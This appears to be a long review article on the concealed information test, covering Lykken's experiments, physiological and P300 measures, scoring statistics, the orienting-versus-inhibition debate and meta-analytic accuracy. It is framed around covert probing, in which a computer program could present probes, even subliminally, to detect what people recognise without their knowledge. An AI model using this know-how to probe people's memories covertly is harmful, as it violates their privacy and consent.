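# Covert probing of recognition memory: the concealed information test, subliminal stimuli and AI systems

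## What is a concealed information test?

A concealed information test (CIT) is a procedure for finding out whether a person recognises a particular fact. An examiner asks a question, presents several possible answers one after another, and records how the person's body or brain responds to each. Only one answer is correct, but the others seem just as likely to anyone who does not know the fact. If the person consistently responds differently to the correct answers across questions, the examiner infers that the person knows them. This inference does not depend on what the person says, so many versions have the person answer "no" to everything, and some require no answer.

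Psychologists developed the test for criminal investigations. A typical question, from Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer (2019), in *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, is about the colour of a stolen bag, with yellow, green, blue, red and black as the possible answers. Someone who took the bag recognises the correct answer, which researchers call the probe, while other people can't tell it from the wrong ones, called irrelevant items. Japan's police run about 5,000 of these tests a year, according to Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023), in *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces*. When Ben-Shakhar (2012) surveyed the field in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, no other country had adopted the test as its standard method, and police in Western countries hardly used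 it.

Nearly all of this work concerns people who know they are being tested, but the basic procedure does not require them to know. In principle, a computer program could insert a probe and a few irrelevant items into an ordinary display and read the responses from a sensor. It could even flash the items too briefly for the person to see them consciously, which would make them subliminal stimuli. Covert probing means presenting test items and recording responses without the person's knowledge.

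### Lykken's two experiments

Research on detecting hidden knowledge goes back to the 1940s, but Ben-Shakhar credits two articles by David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, with making the first real impact. Lykken called the method the guilty knowledge test, a name common in the older literature.

In the first experiment, published in 1959, Lykken recruited 49 male students. Thirteen acted out both a murder and a theft, 24 acted out one of the two, and 12 did neither. The murderer knocked at an office door, played a hand of poker with an assistant, lost, pretended to kill the assistant and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. The thief waited for a woman to leave her office, rubbed his own name out of her desk calendar, took an object such as a watch and hid it in a locker down the hall.

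An interrogator who did not know which group a student belonged to then questioned him about both crimes. The student sat blindfolded, wearing headphones. Electrodes on one hand recorded his skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands, and electrodes on the other delivered shocks. The interrogator told him that a guilty-looking response would bring a shock, though the shocks came at fixed points in the list regardless of his responses. Lykken wanted the students a little anxious, as real suspects would be.

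Each crime had six questions, with about five options apiece. One question was which unusual object had been in the murder room: a record, an easel, a candy box or a chess set. The student only listened. Lykken ranked his responses to the options by size and gave two points if the largest fell on the probe and one point if the second largest did, so scores for each crime ran from 0 to 12. He counted a score of seven or more as guilty. This rule correctly classified 44 of the 50 interrogations of guilty students and all 48 interrogations of students innocent of the crime in question.

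Some of the six misses probably occurred because the students had not noticed the details used in the test. Many students told Lykken afterwards that they had never noticed the chess set or the map on the wall.

The second experiment, published in 1960, tested whether people could beat the method if they understood it. The 20 participants included medical students, psychiatrists, psychologists and secretaries. Each had earlier answered 25 personal questions, such as their father's first name or the street they grew up on. Lykken gave each question six options. He ignored the first in scoring, because many people respond strongly to whatever comes first in a series. The other five were the true answers of five different people, including the participant being tested. Lykken spent fifteen minutes explaining the test to each participant, let them practise producing false responses in front of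 the recording instrument, advised them on the best way to confuse the scoring, and offered ten dollars to anyone who succeeded.

Lykken's scoring method let him match all 20 participants to their own answers. For each of the five sets of answers, he counted how often its 25 items ranked first, second, third, fourth and fifth in response size. A set that means nothing to the person should produce about five of each rank, while a set the person recognises should produce an uneven count. Because the count could be uneven in any direction, people who deliberately responded to all the irrelevant items would still give themselves away, as their own answers would repeatedly rank fourth or fifth.

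The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, for three reasons. Every participant belonged to one of the five sets, so the experiment could not show how often the method would wrongly identify a person with no knowledge. The probes were facts about the participant's own life, which are among the strongest memories people have. Finally, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, since a method that fails that often would still succeed with all 20 people about one time in twenty.

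### How it differs from the polygraph test

A polygraph machine records several bodily signals at once, and an examiner can use one for a concealed information test. But most people use "polygraph test" or "lie detector" to mean a different procedure, the comparison-question test. In that test, the examiner asks direct questions about the crime, such as whether the suspect broke into the jewellery store on Thursday night, and also asks about other misdeeds. The questions about other misdeeds are supposed to trouble an innocent person more than the accusation does, so stronger responses to the accusation count as signs of lying.

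Ben-Shakhar objects that no bodily response is specific to lying. An honest suspect who hears the accusation also has good reason to be alarmed, and that alarm may look the same on the chart as a liar's. Suchotzki and colleagues write that the test therefore lacks an adequate control condition and marks a high proportion of truthful people as liars. They also note that the test remains the most popular method with police and secret services in many countries, and that some, including Belgium, admit its results in court.

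In a concealed information test, the examiner looks for recognition, and each person serves as their own control. A frightened innocent suspect may respond strongly to all five colours of the bag, but fear gives them no way to pick out the right one. Lykken pointed out in 1959 that general nervousness raises all of a person's responses and leaves the comparison between them intact. The test also does not require the person to lie, as his silent students showed, which is important for covert probing.

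A concealed information test can be used in fewer cases than a direct accusation, which an examiner can put to any suspect. The test needs several details that the culprit knows and innocent people do not. A positive result also establishes less than a confession would, because it shows only that the person recognises the details, not how they learned them.

### What examiners measure

The oldest measure is skin conductance, which usually rises more after a recognised item. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) tested people aged 62 to 80. They attached two electrodes to the fingers and measured the largest rise between one and five seconds after each item. They then waited more than 20 seconds before the next item, because the response takes time to fade. However, nine of their 28 participants gave no skin response in at least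 one part of the test.

By contrast, people tend to breathe less after a recognised item, and their heart rate slows. Examiners measure the change in breathing as the length of the line that the breathing trace draws over a fixed period, which was ten seconds in Orthey and colleagues' study. Shallower or slower breathing makes a shorter line. The slower heart rate lengthens the gaps between beats, and Ben-Shakhar notes that the slowing can last 15 seconds.

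Brain measures rely mainly on the P300, a positive wave in the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The wave appears about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a stimulus that is rare and means something to the person. Rosenfeld (2019), in *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, describes one of the first P300 tests, from the late 1980s. Students pretended to steal one of ten objects from a lunch box and then watched object names appear on a screen, about one every three seconds. They pressed one button for a name that had not been in the box and a "no" button for all the others, including the object they had taken.

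Items like that last name are called targets. They keep people's attention on the display, because people have to read every item to spot the target. According to Rosenfeld, the probe typically appears on 15% of trials, the target on 15% and the irrelevant items on the remaining 70%. The probe has to be rare, because a frequent item produces a small P300 even if the person knows it well. Each item appears 20 to 40 times, and the analyst averages the responses so that the P300 stands out from the background activity.

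A reaction-time test needs no sensors. Suchotzki and colleagues asked 27 young prisoners and 25 other young men to imagine stealing a ring and a smartphone from a handbag in a doctor's waiting room. Participants then responded to words on a laptop as fast as they could, answering "yes" to five memorised target words and "no" to all others. On average, the prisoners took 1,033 milliseconds to answer "no" to words from the theft and 744 milliseconds to neutral words. The other men took 1,017 and 786 milliseconds, respectively.

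The newest measures come from eye tracking, and the results depend on how the items are displayed. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* cites earlier studies in which people hiding their recognition of an item looked at it with fewer, longer fixations when the items appeared one at a time, and with more, shorter fixations when all the items appeared together. Millen, Hope and Hillstrom (2020), in *Eye spy a liar*, found fewer fixations on personally familiar faces whether participants admitted or denied knowing them.

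### From a set of responses to a score

One person's skin conductance may rise sharply at every item while another's barely changes, so analysts first put each person's responses on a common scale. The usual way, which Orthey and colleagues followed, is to take the five responses to one round of a question, subtract their mean from the response to the probe, and divide by their standard deviation. If the five rises are 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.10 microsiemens, with the 0.45 on the probe, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation about 0.15, so the probe scores roughly 1.7. Averaging over all the rounds gives one number per person, which should be close to zero for someone who doesn't know the concealed information.

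Rosenfeld's method for the P300 uses only one person's data. A computer draws a random sample, with replacement, from that person's probe trials and another from the irrelevant trials, and checks which sample has the larger average P300. It repeats this 100 times. If the probe average is larger at least 90 times, the examiner classifies the person as knowledgeable. For a naive person, the expected count is about 50.

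Researchers use two figures to describe how well a test separates knowledgeable people from naive ones. The effect size d (Cohen's d) is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their shared standard deviation. If knowledgeable people score 1.0 on average, naive people score 0, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, then d is 2. The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of knowledgeable people a test correctly identifies against the share of naive people it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen knowledgeable person scores higher than a randomly chosen naive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

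One figure converts into the other by the formula

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The reasoning is short. Measure scores in units of the shared standard deviation, and draw one person from each group. The difference between their scores has a mean of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, hence a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is above zero is Φ(d/√2). A d of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, a d of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. The formula holds only if scores in both groups follow normal curves with equal variance, as the documentation of easystats, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, points out. An AUC that researchers compute directly from the scores needs no such assumption.

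These figures are easy to misread. *Decoding deception with the P300*, by Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, notes that most P300 studies have no naive participants and compare responses to the probe with responses to the irrelevant items in knowledgeable people only. The d from such a study measures how far apart those two sets of responses are. It shows how well the test separates knowledgeable people from naive ones only if we assume that naive people would respond to the probe just as knowledgeable people respond to the irrelevant items.

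### How often would an innocent person fail?

The strongest argument for the test is that the examiner can work out the risk of a false accusation beforehand. Take a test of six questions with five options each, and count the questions on which the person's largest response falls on the probe. A naive person has nothing to go on, so this happens with a probability of 1/5 per question. The chance of exactly k such questions out of six is

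C(6, k) × (1/5)^k × (4/5)^(6−k),

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from six. For four or more:

- four questions: 15 × 0.0016 × 0.64 = 0.01536
- five questions: 6 × 0.00032 × 0.8 = 0.00154
- six questions: 1 × 0.000064 = 0.00006

The sum is 0.01696, or about 1.7%. An examiner can reduce this by asking more questions. With ten questions and a threshold of six, the figure falls to 0.6%. Lowering the threshold to three out of six would fail almost 10% of naive people.

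The same arithmetic applies to Lykken's first experiment. His scoring also gave credit for second place, and with five equally plausible options a naive person would reach his cut-off of seven points about 7.7% of the time. Lykken estimated about 2%. At 7.7%, he should have seen three or four false accusations in 48 interrogations, but he saw none, which on this estimate was partly luck.

The calculation assumes that a naive person is equally likely to respond most strongly to any of the five options. Suppose the examiner writes the options carelessly and the probe sounds most like the answer, so it draws the largest response a third of the time instead of a fifth. The chance of four or more out of six then rises from 1.7% to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Asking one question six times is not equivalent to asking six different questions, because any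 bias in its options recurs on every repetition.

### What the test depends on

Five conditions have to hold before a difference in responses means what the examiner takes it to mean.

1. The examiner knows the probe. Someone must know the correct answer to write the question and score it, although the person who reads out the options is better off not knowing, and for some of his 1959 questions Lykken made sure of that by varying the answer at random. Lykken's example of a hopeless case was a gang of armed robbers, one of whom fired a fatal shot. They all know the same details, so no detail singles out the killer. For cases in which the examiner has only a list of possible answers, researchers have devised a variant called the searching CIT.

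2. People without the knowledge find all the items equally plausible. Careless wording can break this condition, and so can a newspaper report or a talkative detective. Ben-Shakhar describes one precaution, which is to show suspects the items before the test so that they can point out any they have already heard about.

3. The person learned the item and still remembers it. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, had 20 people carry out a mock crime and tested them a week later. Skin conductance responses were larger for details central to the crime than for peripheral ones, while the P300 depended less on that distinction.

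4. The person attends to the item. Lykken's blindfolded students had only to listen, which left him no way to check that they did. Targets provide one: Rosenfeld discards the results of anyone who misses them.

5. Nothing else makes the probe stand out. The P300 follows any item that differs visibly from its neighbours, as *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test* explains, so a probe in a longer word or a brighter picture could produce one in a person who knows nothing about the crime. Position matters too, which is why Lykken put a filler first in 1960. The same thing can happen to an irrelevant item. If one of the wrong names on the list happens to be the name of the suspect's sister, the suspect may respond to it as strongly as to the probe, and the difference that the examiner is looking for disappears.

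## Why does a recognised item produce a response, and must the person be hiding it?

A person who does not know about a test has no reason to hide anything from it. If the body responds to a probe because the person recognises it, that person should still respond. If it responds because of the strain of hiding that recognition, covert probing will fail because there will be little to measure. Psychologists have defended both explanations, and their experiments suggest that each is right for some measures but not others.

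### Orienting and inhibition

The older explanation relies on the orienting response, the automatic reaction to a new or personally significant stimulus. This response includes the changes in skin conductance, breathing and heart rate that examiners look for, as Ben-Shakhar notes, and also a widening of the pupils. Evgeny Sokolov, the Soviet psychologist whose work in the 1960s shaped the theory, noted that significant stimuli produce larger orienting responses and that these fade more slowly with repetition. Lykken later applied the idea to his own test, writing that for a guilty suspect the correct option has a "signal value" that the other options lack. On this view, a suspect can respond without lying or even worrying about the test, as long as the probe means something to them.

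The rival explanation is arousal inhibition. On this account, a suspect who recognises the stolen bag feels a surge of arousal and tries to damp it down to avoid detection. The attempt backfires because suppressing arousal has bodily effects of its own. *Unraveling the roles of orienting and inhibition in the Concealed Information Test* (klein Selle, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) notes that people who suppress their emotions in experiments show bodily changes much like those that follow a probe. The paper distinguishes arousal inhibition from response inhibition, which means holding back the truthful answer. A suspect who stays silent gives no false answer but can still try to inhibit arousal.

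Early attempts to separate the two explanations compared people who were highly motivated to beat the test with people who were less motivated. Klein Selle and colleagues identify two flaws in this design. The less motivated people were still hiding something, so they may still have suppressed their arousal. They also had less reason to care about the probe, which could have weakened their orienting response too. The team instead gave the comparison group an equally strong motive to be found out.

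### Hiding compared with revealing

*Orienting versus inhibition in the Concealed Information Test* (2016) tested 148 students. Half imagined that they were suspects and tried to avoid detection, while the other half imagined that they were witnesses and tried to be detected. Everyone stayed silent. The crime details should have been about equally significant to both groups, but only the suspects had a reason to suppress their arousal. Skin conductance rose by a similar amount in both groups after the crime details were presented, but the heart slowed and breathing decreased only in the suspects.

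In the 2017 experiment, 109 students each supplied four highly significant personal details (first name, last name, mother's name and country of birth) and four less significant ones (age, identity number, academic major and current city). The students also crossed out any wrong answers that meant something to them, so that names such as a sister's would not be used as irrelevant items. The researchers offered 55 students a bonus of about three dollars for keeping their details hidden, and the other 54 the same bonus for letting the computer find them. They told both groups that the body reacts automatically to such details.

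The experiment had no naive participants, so the researchers simulated them. They had standardised the responses, so a naive person's response to any one probe should average zero with a standard deviation of one. The mean of eight independent responses then has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and the researchers drew the naive scores from a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The table shows how well each measure separated the real students from the simulated ones. A positive d means a change in the direction that examiners expect.

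| Measure | d when hiding | AUC when hiding | d when revealing | AUC when revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 2.05 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Breathing | 1.33 | 0.83 | −0.96 | 0.26 |
| Heart rate | 1.35 | 0.83 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Among students who wanted to be found, heart rate was no better than chance at identifying them. These students breathed more deeply or faster after their own details, so the usual scoring of breathing would have ranked most of them below naive people. Eleven of the students admitted to altering their breathing on purpose, and the other 42 showed a smaller change in the same direction.

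Highly significant details produced larger skin responses than less significant ones. In the group that was hiding its recognition, the AUC for skin conductance was 0.91 for highly significant details and 0.82 for less significant ones. Breathing and heart rate did not differ reliably between the two kinds of detail.

klein Selle and colleagues call this pattern response fractionation. On their account, skin conductance reflects orienting, while breathing and heart rate reflect the effort to suppress arousal. The second half of the account has much stronger support than the first. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The evidence that hiding changes the response was over a million to one for heart rate and over a trillion to one for breathing. For skin conductance, the factor favoured no difference by only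 3.12 to one, just past the conventional threshold of three. The fall in its AUC from 0.92 to 0.84 could be chance (p = 0.10), but hiding may also add something to the skin response that a sample of this size could not confirm.

A later study, *Hide or Seek?* (klein Selle, Agari and Ben-Shakhar, 2019), tested 38 students, who concealed information at some points and revealed it at others. Skin conductance rose in both conditions, but heart rate and breathing fell only when the students were concealing. The researchers also recorded skin conductance around the decision itself and found larger anticipatory responses when students decided to conceal, a decision that someone who does not know about the test never makes.

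A person who wants to be detected is still a poor substitute for a person who knows nothing about the test. The students in the reveal groups expected the probes and had a reason to care about them. In the 2017 experiment they also reported some effort to suppress arousal, rating it 2.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the students who were hiding their recognition.

Two further papers suggest that this matters even for skin conductance. Rosenfeld, Davydova and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, note that people with a financial reason to beat the test usually produce larger skin responses. This is consistent with the orienting account, since a reward makes the probe more important, but a person unaware of the test would have no such reward. klein Selle and Ben-Shakhar (2023), in *A new theoretical perspective on concealed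 information detection*, argue that the size of the test's effect depends on voluntary orienting, in which a person chooses to attend to a stimulus, rather than involuntary orienting, in which the stimulus captures attention by itself. If they are right, a recognised item may produce a much smaller response when the person has no reason to examine it.

### Does the P300 depend on hiding?

Since the P300 follows rare and meaningful items, it should behave much like skin conductance. klein Selle, Gueta and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-based concealed memory detection is driven mainly by orientation to salient items*, found that it did. Participants tried to conceal their identity in one condition and to reveal it in the other. The P300 difference between probes and irrelevant items was similarly large in both, and it was larger for highly significant details. A machine-learning algorithm trained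 on the whole brain response detected more people than the P300 alone, and hiding made little difference to its results either.

In *The role of deception in P300 memory detection*, Verschuere, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2009) tested 34 volunteers with their own names as the probes. Some denied recognising their name and others answered truthfully. The P300 effect was significant among the truth-tellers, so the test did not require deception, but the researchers also found clear signs that answering deceptively improved detection.

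Rosenfeld, Hu and Pederson (2012) concluded that people's awareness that they are deceiving improves detection. Rosenfeld, Ozsan and Ward (2017) compared 15 people who pretended to commit a crime shown in a video with 16 who pretended to witness it. Both groups had a larger P300 to the probe than to the irrelevant items, but the difference was significantly larger in the pretend criminals.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, found the reverse. They had 20 students steal a pair of earrings from a safe box and told them to suppress their responses to the stolen item. They showed another 20 a video of the theft and told them to respond naturally. All 40 then saw the names of six items, 40 times each, and pressed a key only for the target, a wallet.

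The researchers used a statistical method to separate overlapping brain waves and found two that resembled the P300. The earlier one peaked about 400 milliseconds after an item and was larger for the earrings than for the irrelevant items, with no clear evidence that the two groups differed. The later one peaked at about 590 milliseconds and was 7.4 microvolts larger for the earrings than for the irrelevant items in the witnesses, but only 1.7 microvolts larger in the thieves. The experiment does not isolate the effect of hiding, because the thieves had carried out the theft while the witnesses had only watched it.

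One wave did seem to depend on hiding. In the thieves, but not the witnesses, the earrings produced a slow negative wave at the front of the head that peaked almost two seconds after the item appeared. Across all participants, those who reported more effort at suppression tended to have a more negative wave (r = −0.37). Feng and colleagues had expected a similar wave to appear much earlier and found this one in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

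Several differences between the experiments may explain why the P300 results conflict.

The first is the goal of the people who hid nothing. Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues (2013) suggest that intending to conceal the probe may enlarge the P300 by making the probe more salient. Trying to reveal the probe would presumably also make it more salient, which would explain why concealing and revealing had similar effects in 2021. Verschuere and colleagues' truth-tellers were trying to do neither. Of all these participants, they are the most like someone who does not know about a test, and the test seemed to work less well on them than on the deceivers.

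Rosenfeld's group also used a different button task in 2017, the complex trial protocol. As Knappe and colleagues describe it, the person presses the same key for a probe or an irrelevant item, then about a second later decides whether a second item is a target. Feng and colleagues suggest that a suspect who wants to suppress any reaction to the probe, but has to press a key for it, ends up paying it more attention. Feng's participants pressed no key for the earrings, so the thieves could turn their attention away from the word. Some of them may have done so, which would have made their P300 smaller.

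The time between items may affect the waves linked to suppression. Feng and colleagues left at least 2.5 seconds between items and argue that the 1.3 seconds used in the 2021 study may have been too short for people to suppress their arousal.

The remaining possibility is that the results conflict by chance. Most of these experiments had 20 people or fewer in each group, so a few unusual responders can make a difference appear, vanish or change direction. Incentives alone seem unlikely to explain the conflict. Rosenfeld, Davydova and colleagues found that money did not affect the P300 in the complex trial protocol, though it usually affects skin conductance.

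### Reaction times and the conflict over what to press

In the usual reaction-time test, the person has to press "unfamiliar" for something familiar. The leading explanation for the slower answers is response conflict, in which recognition prompts the person to press the "familiar" key and stopping that impulse takes time. *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* (klein Selle, Or and colleagues, 2023) describes evidence that people using gaming keyboards that register very slight finger movements more often began to press the wrong key for probes than for irrelevant items. In a 2015 experiment by Suchotzki and others, participants admitted knowing half of the probes and denied knowing the rest. Probes produced a skin response even when participants admitted knowing them, but slowed their answers only when they denied it.

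The 2023 experiment tested whether conflict explains all of the slowing. The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran it online, with 292 people in the analysis. Each participant's probes were either two personal names, such as their mother's, or two cities, such as their place of birth. One group sorted the items with keys for "familiar" and "unfamiliar" and had to press "unfamiliar" for their own details. The other group sorted the same items with keys for "city" and "name". In the second group, someone born in Haifa pressed "city" when Haifa appeared, which was true and created no conflict.

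The probes slowed the first group by an average of 36 milliseconds and the second by 23. The AUC, again calculated against simulated naive people, was 0.84 with conflict and 0.74 without it. Conflict therefore explains part of the slowing, but some remains when people answer truthfully. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from orienting, since a significant item can briefly interrupt whatever a person is doing. This fits the finding that names slowed the second group by 30 milliseconds and cities, which the researchers assumed were less significant, by 15.

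These figures probably overstate what would happen with unaware people. Both groups had been told to conceal their details and had read that only highly intelligent people with strong willpower could succeed. The participants also rated the irrelevant items as more significant than their own names and cities. Some may have thought they still had to conceal the truth, and the researchers concede that they cannot tell from the ratings whether the conflict itself made the probes more significant.

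In some tasks, the recognised item has nothing to do with the correct answer. In one that klein Selle and colleagues describe, a concealed picture and a neutral picture appeared together, then two dots replaced one of them. Participants had to report whether the dots were side by side or one above the other. They were slightly slower when the dots replaced the concealed picture. A task like this would be easy to present as an ordinary game, but these participants were still trying to hide their recognition.

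### What should remain when a person conceals nothing

Everyone in these experiments knew about the test, so predictions about people who do not know are an extrapolation.

Skin conductance should still rise after a recognised item, though probably by less than in the laboratory. The reduction should be smallest for information that always matters to a person, such as their own name, and largest for details that matter mainly because of the test, such as the colour of a stolen bag. A thief has every reason to react to that colour when questioned by the police, but may barely notice it in an advertisement. klein Selle and colleagues add that skin responses fade faster with repetition than changes in breathing and heart rate do, which limits how often a prober could usefully repeat a question.

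The P300 should also remain when the person isn't hiding anything. In the P300 experiments above, every group with nothing to hide produced a larger P300 to the probe, including the truth-tellers in 2009 and the witnesses in 2017 and 2024. But a difference is easier to find in a group average than in one person, and the 2009 and 2012 results suggest that a prober would miss more people when they are not hiding anything. If the slow frontal wave does come from suppression, it should disappear completely.

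An unaware person's breathing and heart rate should reveal little or nothing. The evidence is slightly weaker for heart rate, because the longer breathing in the 2017 reveal group may have hidden some slowing of the heart. Even so, the usual scoring for both measures would mostly reflect an effort that such a person does not make.

If the person is pressing keys and can answer truthfully, recognition should still affect their reaction times, but less than when they are hiding it. The AUC of 0.74 is best treated as an upper limit, because it comes from people who were trying to conceal familiar names and cities.

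The effect of recognition on eye movements may depend less on hiding, since Millen and colleagues found it with familiar faces even when people admitted recognising them. Their participants had a reason to look at the faces, however, and someone browsing a crowded screen may not look at the probe.

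## How accurate is the test, and what does a positive result show?

In laboratory experiments, the test is much better than guessing at separating people who know a fact from people who don't. The best estimates come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues, 2014) covered skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and the P300. A 2025 analysis by Knappe and colleagues combined 54 sets of results for the P300 alone. Both included only experiments that used a mock crime or personal details, such as the participants' own names.

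They report d*, a version of Cohen's d that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. The correction is minor, lowering a d of 2.88 to 2.78 for a sample of 12 knowledgeable and 12 naive people.

The table shows their averages converted to AUCs. Its last column gives the share of knowledgeable people an examiner would detect with the cut-off set so that 10% of naive people fail. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the naive average, and the share of knowledgeable people who score above it is Φ(d − 1.28).

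| Measure | d* | AUC | Knowledgeable people detected at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance (2014) | 1.55 | 0.86 | 61% |
| Breathing (2014) | 1.11 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Heart rate (2014) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 35% |
| P300 (2014) | 1.89 | 0.91 | 73% |
| P300 (2025) | 1.59 | 0.87 | 62% |

Based on the 2025 figure, an examiner who allows 10 false alarms per 100 naive people would still miss 38 of every 100 knowledgeable ones. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 would raise the misses to about 77.

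Results also vary widely around the average. Knappe and colleagues' 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, runs from 0.31 to 2.87. These effects correspond to AUCs of 0.59, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.98, which is close to perfect. At a 10% false alarm rate, a test at the low end would detect 17% of knowledgeable people, compared with 94% at the high end. Anyone building a new P300 test therefore can't assume that it will reach an AUC of 0.87.

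Some of the variation comes from the kind of memory tested. In the 2025 analysis, the average was 1.95 for personal details (AUC 0.92) and 1.11 for mock crimes (AUC 0.78). Several of the mock-crime groups used tricks to hide their recognition, which lowered their average. Once Knappe and colleagues allowed for this and for the type of button task, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Meijer and colleagues found that the P300 outperformed skin conductance with personal details but not with mock crimes.

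Skin conductance depends more on motivation. Ben-Shakhar describes what seems to have been an early version of Meijer and colleagues' analysis, in which the average d was 1.89 for participants who had an incentive or instructions to avoid detection and 1.45 for those with little motivation. The lower figure, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.85, is the better guide to covert probing, though it may still be too high for people who don't know about the test. Tests with at least six questions averaged a d of 1.99, and shorter ones averaged 1.45.

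### Why the averages are probably too high

Much of the P300's good record comes from items such as the participant's own name. The facts a prober usually wants to test for may be much less prominent in memory.

Many of the participants were also answering deceptively, which seems to make them easier to detect. Knappe and colleagues list detection rates for two experiments that compared deceivers with other people who had the knowledge being tested. In Verschuere and colleagues' experiment with people's own names, the test detected 75% of the deceivers but only 44% of the truth-tellers. In the 2012 experiment by Rosenfeld, Hu and Pederson, it detected all ten people in the deception group and five of the ten in the comparison group. The groups were small, but in both experiments the test missed about half of the people outside the deception group.

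Small groups are a problem throughout, with fewer than 20 knowledgeable participants in 49 of the 54 sets of results. Estimates from such small samples vary widely, and journals are more likely to publish the larger ones. Knappe and colleagues used only peer-reviewed papers and acknowledge that they did not formally assess this publication bias. The P300 estimate has fallen over time, from 2.55 in the early version that Ben-Shakhar described in 2012 to 1.89 in the version published in 2014 and 1.59 in 2025.

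The evidence also comes from few laboratories. Ben-Shakhar notes that Rosenfeld's group had produced 80% of the P300 studies in that early version. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, knew of only one independent group that had tested Rosenfeld's complex trial protocol, and it largely reproduced his results. The other main source of P300 studies is Lawrence Farwell, none of whose studies is among the 54. He runs the company Brain Fingerprinting Laboratories and has never published a case in which his method gave a wrong answer. Critics object that he describes his scoring too vaguely for anyone else to repeat it.

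In 23 of the 54 experiments, the researchers tested no naive people and used assumed or simulated ones instead. A simulated person never responds to an irrelevant item for personal reasons, but the substitution seems to have made little difference to the average, which was 1.61 in experiments with real naive participants and 1.56 in the others. The real participants were also an easy case, because the experimenters had made sure that they knew nothing about the probe.

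Knappe and colleagues left out experiments in which innocent participants had learned the crime details, and those in which people had only seen, imagined or planned the crime. These exclusions raised the average, though investigators would meet both situations in practice. Knappe and colleagues also left out studies with perfect hit rates, which lowered the average.

The analysis contains no field studies, and most participants were healthy young adults, typically university students. Depression and substance use, which are common among criminal suspects, can alter the P300.

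### Memories of ordinary events

People learn most facts without trying to memorise them, and the test has had mixed results in detecting such memories. In *Examining levels of processing using verbal & pictorial stimuli*, Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues (2023) tried to independently replicate the mock-theft experiments from Rosenfeld's laboratory. They also varied how thoroughly participants processed what they had stolen.

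The analysis of the first experiment included 41 students. Thirteen walked to a nearby room, found a backpack, took the only object inside, a silver watch, and came straight back for the test. Another 14 also took the watch but then completed 12 sentences about it, writing "watch" in ten of the gaps. The researchers called these conditions shallow and deep processing. The remaining 14 students stole nothing. Everyone then saw the word "watch" mixed in with six others, such as "sunglasses" and "camera". The second experiment, with 43 students, used pictures instead of words, and the deep processing group answered questions about the watch, such as what time it showed.

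| Items on screen | Processing | AUC | Thieves identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Shallow | 0.62 | 2 of 13 |
| Words | Deep | 0.68 | 1 of 14 |
| Pictures | Shallow | 0.76 | 6 of 14 |
| Pictures | Deep | 0.94 | 9 of 15 |

With words, neither group's AUC differed reliably from chance. The average in ten earlier studies that used words was 0.88, above the confidence intervals of both groups. The thieves remembered the watch (12 of the 13 in the shallow group said afterwards that they had recognised the word), but the P300 did not show it.

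Funicelli and colleagues suggest that the theft they staged may have been too dull, whereas thieves in Rosenfeld's studies sometimes had to get past secretaries without arousing suspicion. However, Funicelli and colleagues also point out that Ward and Rosenfeld (2017) detected 87% and 93% of two groups of thieves after an equally undramatic theft.

The last row of the table shows that a test can have a high AUC and still miss many guilty people. The AUC covers every cut-off, but Funicelli and colleagues had to choose one, and they used Rosenfeld's rule of 90 out of 100. No innocent student failed in either experiment, but with only 28 of them, the true false-alarm rate under this rule could still be as high as about 10%. A lower threshold would probably have caught more thieves but might have produced some false alarms.

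The most encouraging result comes from Meixner and Rosenfeld (2014), whose participants wore a small video camera for four hours while they went about their day. The next day, 12 of them saw words for things they had done, mixed with words of the same kind for things they had not. Someone who had gone to a grocery store, for instance, might also see "movie theater" and "mall". Another 12 people saw only words unrelated to their activities. The P300 separated the two groups perfectly.

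Nobody had asked these participants to memorise anything, so the experiment is closer to real life than a staged theft. But the researchers chose activities that people would probably have paid attention to, and they tested the participants only a day later. With only 12 knowledgeable people, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%.

Longer delays before the test seem to weaken responses to minor details the most. Rissman and Murphy describe an experiment in which students stole an exam paper from a professor's mailbox. The P300 test worked as well a month later as it did immediately, but the exam was what the students had set out to steal. In three experiments that Ben-Shakhar reviews, participants tested one or two weeks after a mock crime had forgotten some details, mostly peripheral ones such as a picture on the wall, and those details no longer produced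 a distinctive response. Gamer and Berti found a P300 to peripheral details after a week, but 18 of their 20 participants still remembered all of those details.

### Brain scans and the feeling of recognition

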